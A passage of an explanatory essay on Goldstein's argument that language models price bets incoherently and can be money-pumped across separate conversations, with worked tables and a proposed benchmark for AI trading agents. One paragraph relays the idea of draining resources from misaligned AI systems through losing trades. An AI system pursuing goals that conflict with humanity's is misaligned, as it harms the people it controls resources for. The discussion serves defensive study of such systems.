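| Opinion 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will put A at 30% and B at 40%, as in opinion 1. But it will put "A or B" at 30%, because opinions 2 and 3 both give that figure and together outweigh opinion 1. The three answers are incoherent even though each opinion is coherent. A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this by averaging the three opinions, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%.

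Goldstein turns these answers into bets with a prompt that sets up a casino. The model gets a budget of $1,000 and has to name the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if a claim is true. With the probabilities above, the model buys A for $30, buys B for $40, and sells "A or B" for $30. Before anyone knows the result, it has paid $40 more than it received.

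| What happens | Paid up front | Winnings | Owed on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −$40 | +$100 | −$100 | −$40 |
| B is true | −$40 | +$100 | −$100 | −$40 |
| Neither is true | −$40 | $0 | $0 | −$40 |

The bookmaker doesn't need to deceive the model or have information it lacks, and he doesn't need to bargain, because the model supplies the prices.

### Whose $40 it is

Nobody owns the $1,000 in the casino prompt, but the $40 becomes a real loss when someone bets real money on the model's answers, as a client might after asking for forecasts.

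The model itself loses something only if it values the budget, and Goldstein suggests it might not. He imagines an agent trapped inside a language model, with coherent beliefs and goals of its own but no interest in casino money. To find out whether it cared about the money, one would have to see what it would give up elsewhere to win more in the casino. Without such evidence, the loss shows that the three forecasts conflict, but not that the model has failed by its own standards.

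Goldstein also discusses researchers who look for a model's beliefs in its internal states instead of its answers. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", and others train a classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity how likely a sentence is to be true. These probabilities could be coherent even when the model's answers aren't. Goldstein doubts that they count as beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a language model picks words by their probability.

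A client can benefit from the model's internal figures whether or not they are beliefs. In Goldstein's example, software outside the model could take the probability-weighted average of the possible answers and quote prices of $21, $25 and $46, which would leave the bookmaker no sure profit. The software has to use the average because the median answers are 20%, 20% and 30%, and a client who traded on them would lose $10.

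### Cycles from coherent rankings

Goldstein's money pump has the same structure as the board of directors that votes in a cycle. Suppose the model's probabilities reflect four possible rankings of three options:

- A, then B, then C, with probability 0.4
- B, then C, then A, with probability 0.2
- C, then A, then B, with probability 0.2
- C, then B, then A, with probability 0.2

Rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it gives the same answers when each swap costs a small fee, a broker can lead it around the cycle and collect a fee at each swap.

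In practice, chatbots usually choose at random among the more probable answers. Goldstein says this makes matters worse, because a model can then contradict itself even if it gives weight to only two rankings. Random choice also makes cycles harder to measure. To illustrate, suppose we ask four imaginary agents about each pair once, in separate conversations, and calculate how often their three answers form a cycle in either direction. The last column gives the average number of offers a broker must make to move each agent once around the cycle, if he can repeat an offer after a refusal and the fee is too small to affect the agent's choices.

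| Agent | Chance that three answers form a cycle | Average offers per trip round the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most probable answer | 100% | 3 |
| Picks answers in proportion to their probability | 28% | 5 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 25% | 6 |
| Has a coherent ranking but chooses at random 5% of the time | 2.4% | about 42 |

The second agent is almost impossible to distinguish from one that chooses by coin toss in a single run. An experimenter would need to ask about each pair a few hundred times to be confident that it prefers one option 60% of the time. The last agent resembles one that Goldstein describes as mostly maximising expected value, and a patient broker can exploit even that agent. An agent that trades thousands of times for a client therefore needs some protection from its occasional errors as well as from any cycle in its preferences.

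### Separate conversations, one account

Goldstein assumes that each question comes in a new conversation. If a model has already priced A at $30 and B at $40 in the same conversation, it can add those prices to get $70 for "A or B". Goldstein accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within one conversation. He suggests that each conversation, or "context", might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and preferences.

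This matters a lot when the model spends a client's money, because the account carries over between conversations. Suppose a company uses the model to trade and starts a new conversation for every order. One conversation buys A for $30, another buys B for $40, and a third sells "A or B" for $30. Each price is coherent on its own, and if each conversation is a separate agent, none of them has accepted a losing set of bets, but the company has still lost $40.

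The case then resembles Christensen and his wife, who lost money from their joint assets though neither was incoherent. The loss is evidence against the arrangement, which the company could fix by giving each conversation a record of the bets the account already holds. If the model as a whole is the agent, the same loss is evidence that its outputs are incoherent. Goldstein leaves open which view of language models is better.

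He also suggests that people might use this weakness against AI systems that came to control large resources and pursued goals that conflict with humanity's, by taking those resources through a series of losing trades. It wouldn't matter whether the systems minded the loss or knew they were exploitable. Keeping conversations short would help, since a system that remembers its earlier choices can avoid the pump. But a short memory also exposes an honest client's account to any broker who notices it, so the client has reason to want a system with a longer memory.

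### How uncertain the model has to be

The title of Goldstein's article says that language models can never be ideally rational, but his argument depends on how uncertain they are. If opinion 1 had a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would outweigh the other two together. A model that always gave its most probable answer would then follow opinion 1 on every question, and its prices would be $30, $40 and $70. Goldstein himself states that, for such a model, his example works only when no single opinion has a weight of 0.5 or more.

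He expects real models to be uncertain enough. Their training text contains many conflicting claims about probabilities, so they predict it best by spreading the weight across several answers. Training also penalises extreme predictions. A model could avoid incoherent answers by making its figure for "A or B" depend on its answers about A and B, but it would then predict human writing less accurately.

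This argument is good for a model trained only to predict text, but less convincing for one that a developer has trained further. Goldstein mentions training on human feedback in a footnote and treats it as irrelevant, because such a model still picks words by their probability. But that training can change the probabilities. If a developer rewarded a model for betting profitably, it could learn to answer "$21" almost every time it was asked about A, even if it was very unsure whether A was true. Goldstein allows that such a model is conceptually possible, so experiments are needed to find out how often models make incoherent bets.

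The experiments he cites concern simpler failures. Language models trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often could not answer a question that reversed it. For example, a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could fail to answer who the first woman in space was. GPT-4 did this much less often than GPT-3, so this inconsistency became less common as models grew. Both models are now several generations old, and failing to recall a fact is quite different from paying for a cycle of trades.

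Goldstein says it is hard to tell how widespread incoherent choices are, and proposes a benchmark to compare their rate in models and humans. For an agent that trades for a client, the benchmark would also have to separate incoherence from other reasons for losing money. Suppose an AI buyer loses $300 of the client's money in a trial and gains nothing in return. To find out why, the experimenter could repeat the trial, changing one thing each time.

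| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | offer every swap in both directions, many times | its usual choices form a cycle |
| Deception | correct any false information before it chooses | it loses less |
| Poor bargaining | replace negotiation with fixed, fair prices | it loses less |
| Weak concern for the client's money | charge it something it cares about more | it refuses fees it used to accept |

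A single trial could produce more than one of these results. For example, a buyer with cyclic preferences might also believe a false claim about delivery times, so correcting the claim would remove only part of the loss. If the buyer goes round the cycle only when each offer comes in a new conversation, the experimenter should repeat the trial, giving the buyer a full record of earlier trades, before concluding that its preferences need to change.
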